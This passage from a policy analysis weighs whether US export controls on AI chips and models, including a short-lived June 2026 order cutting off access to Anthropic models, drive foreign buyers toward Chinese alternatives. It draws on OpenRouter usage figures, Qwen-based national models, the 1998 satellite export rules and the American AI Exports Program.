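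Some companies quickly used this fear in their marketing. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, said the order confirmed the danger of depending on a few technology giants. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open models. Palantir sells the software that customers would use alongside those models, so it doesn't need Anthropic or OpenAI to succeed.

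### Do the costs compound too?

Two controls together can raise a rival's costs by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the harm to American sales could compound in the same way. In an example with invented numbers, a friendly government is buying chips and models. It values American chips and American models at 5 more each than the Chinese versions. Combining one country's chips with the other's models lowers the value of the purchase by 4, because engineers have to make them work together. A US control lowers the value of whatever it covers by 7, because of delays and the risk of losing supply. The table shows how much each purchase is worth compared with buying everything from China.

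| US controls | All American | American chips, Chinese models | Chinese chips, American models | All Chinese | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | All American |
| Chips only | 3 | −6 | 1 | 0 | All American |
| Models only | 3 | 1 | −6 | 0 | All American |
| Both | −4 | −6 | −6 | 0 | All Chinese |

Either control alone loses the United States no sales, but the two together lose it both the chip sale and the model sale. This result depends on the cost of mixing US and foreign products. If mixing were free, each control would lose only the sale of the product it restricts, and the loss from both controls would be the sum of the two.

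Countries can currently use American chips alongside Chinese models, or the reverse, fairly easily. The Chinese model Kimi K3 runs on Nvidia chips, and an office in a country that relies on Huawei chips can use Claude over the internet if Anthropic sells there. The United Arab Emirates buys large numbers of American chips, while its K2-Think model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Each control is therefore more likely to add its own drawbacks than to worsen the other's. This could change as Chinese developers adapt their models to Huawei's chips and American companies start selling chips and models as a single package.

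Trust may work differently. A minister who has watched Washington switch off a model may start to worry about chips as well, even if no chip control applies to the minister's country. The first control would then cause most of the loss of trust, and adding a second would reduce trust less than it would have on its own.

### What the OpenRouter figures show

Critics often support the argument about lost customers with figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* dates a 61% figure to late February, more than three months before the June order, so the figure can't show how customers reacted to the order.

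The figure covers only the ten most popular models on one platform, although that article's headline calls it a share of the global market. Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens those ten models handled. The whole platform handled 12.1 trillion tokens a week, which brings the share down to about 44%. Later figures come from The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, Minevich's *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026), and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

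| Period | Chinese share | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | 61% | Tokens of the ten most used models | ITC.ua |
| From 8 February 2026 | Over 30% every week, at times 46% | All traffic | The Decoder |
| August 2026 | Over 60% | All traffic | Minevich |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | All traffic, counting only the Chinese models in the top nine | Yicai Global |

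The share seems to have risen between spring and August, which would fit a loss of trust after June but also the release of cheap new models such as Kimi K3. By November, Chinese models had led the platform for 30 weeks in a row, starting around the beginning of May, before the order. A single DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, or nearly a third.

Price explains much of this. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less, according to The Decoder, and the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save millions of dollars. Many of the users are American. OpenRouter's chief operating officer said that American companies use Chinese models disproportionately for long automated tasks, which use a lot of tokens.

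A large share of tokens can bring in a small share of the money. In February, MiniMax charged $1.10 per million tokens of output and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. If every Chinese model cost as much as MiniMax's and every other model as much as Opus, a 61% share of output tokens would earn:

(61 × 1.10) ÷ (61 × 1.10 + 39 × 25) ≈ 6% of spending

OpenRouter's data also leave out most of the market. Yicai Global notes that they exclude model makers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. They therefore miss many customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, who use the first three, and many users of Chinese open models, who run the models themselves. The figures show that developers who can easily switch models choose Chinese ones for a lot of low-priced work, but not which models governments trust. Nvidia also still makes money when Chinese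 models run on its chips.

### National models built on Qwen

National AI projects are better evidence of what governments want, because a government that builds on a model expects to use it for years. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen. Two days after the June order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model that is also built on Qwen.

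Graylin and Rosenwasser deny that the timing was a coincidence. Z.ai and Rio may well have chosen their dates or their advertising to exploit the order, but such a model takes more than two days to build. The decisions to use Qwen must have come earlier, when American companies were still selling access to their best models freely. A government that wants to retrain a model and keep it on its own computers needs the weights, which the leading American developers don't release. Lifting an export control would not give it those weights, though publishing a strong American open model might meet its need.

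The effects of the chip and model controls could compound in Brazil and Singapore. Both lost access to two American models in June, like every other country, and both are among the five countries for which BIS added chip licence requirements in November. If their governments now start buying Huawei chips to run Qwen, the critics' argument will look much stronger.

### The satellite rules of 1998

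The best-known precedent for losing customers this way is a satellite export rule, which Todd Tiahrt compares with chip controls. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Tiahrt, who voted for the measure, writes in Townhall that he now regrets its effects. Foreign manufacturers sold satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free", and the Defense and State Departments eventually concluded that the rules were harming American industry and national security.

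The satellite precedent fits models better than chips. Satellite buyers could turn to capable foreign manufacturers, and anyone who wants a model can download a good Chinese one. Buyers of advanced chips have far less choice, since Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. That may protect American chip sales for several years, but the satellite rules lasted nearly 15 years, long enough for competitors to catch up.

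Tiahrt's most useful point is that no administration could correct the satellite controls by itself, because Congress had written them into law. By contrast, BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it, and Commerce withdrew the Anthropic order after 18 days. The three export-control bills in this year's defence package would be harder to undo, although the chip sales ban in one of them has a minimum term of only 18 months. Tiahrt wants Congress to leave the bills out of the package and the government to concentrate on prohibited buyers and the middlemen who supply them.

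### Exemptions and the American AI Exports Program

Supporters of controls can answer much of this by exempting allies. Katten emphasise that the November rule does not ban sales of American chips to data centres in allied countries. Operators that rent little computing power to Chinese companies can mostly carry on as before. But in the five countries with new licence requirements, BIS exempted companies headquartered in the United States but not local ones, which a Brazilian operator may see as a favour to its American competitors.

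G7 leaders discussed a network of "trusted partners" that would have guaranteed access to American models even if Washington restricts them again. 24tv.ua notes that it was unclear how many organisations the network would cover, or whether it would help an ordinary start-up that lost access to a model overnight.

The Trump administration's main answer is the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications to foreign buyers. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups with 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American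 CEOs* reports that selected groups get government help with marketing but no contract.

Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the government also gives selected groups priority when it reviews their exports. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which disagree about open models, could all benefit. Before the list came out, The Wall Street Journal expected the government to choose all three, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*.

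Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. To win over countries that might otherwise choose China, the government would have to concentrate on buyers who are undecided or short of money. Rich countries that already want American chips mostly need permission to buy them. Qatar got permission in November through a separate agreement covering tens of billions of dollars of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

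Complete packages also carry the risk in the table above. If a buyer has to take American chips and models together, doubts about either can lead it to reject both. A second application route, which opened on 30 November, reduces this risk by letting groups offer only the parts that a particular deal needs. But marketing help and faster licences only make American AI easier to buy. They don't guarantee that Washington won't cut off access later, which was Macron's complaint.

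Supporters can also point out that Washington restored access to Fable quickly. A customer that saw a one-in-ten chance each year of another 18-day shutdown would expect to lose an average of 1.8 days of service a year, or about 0.5%. Most businesses would accept that for a clearly better model. A hospital or a team defending a power grid might not, but it could keep an open model ready as a backup instead of giving up American models.

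The backup would often be Chinese. MacCarthy expects other governments to resist any American campaign for a worldwide boycott of Chinese models, like the one against Huawei's telecoms equipment, because they won't give up their only alternative to a supplier that has already cut them off once.
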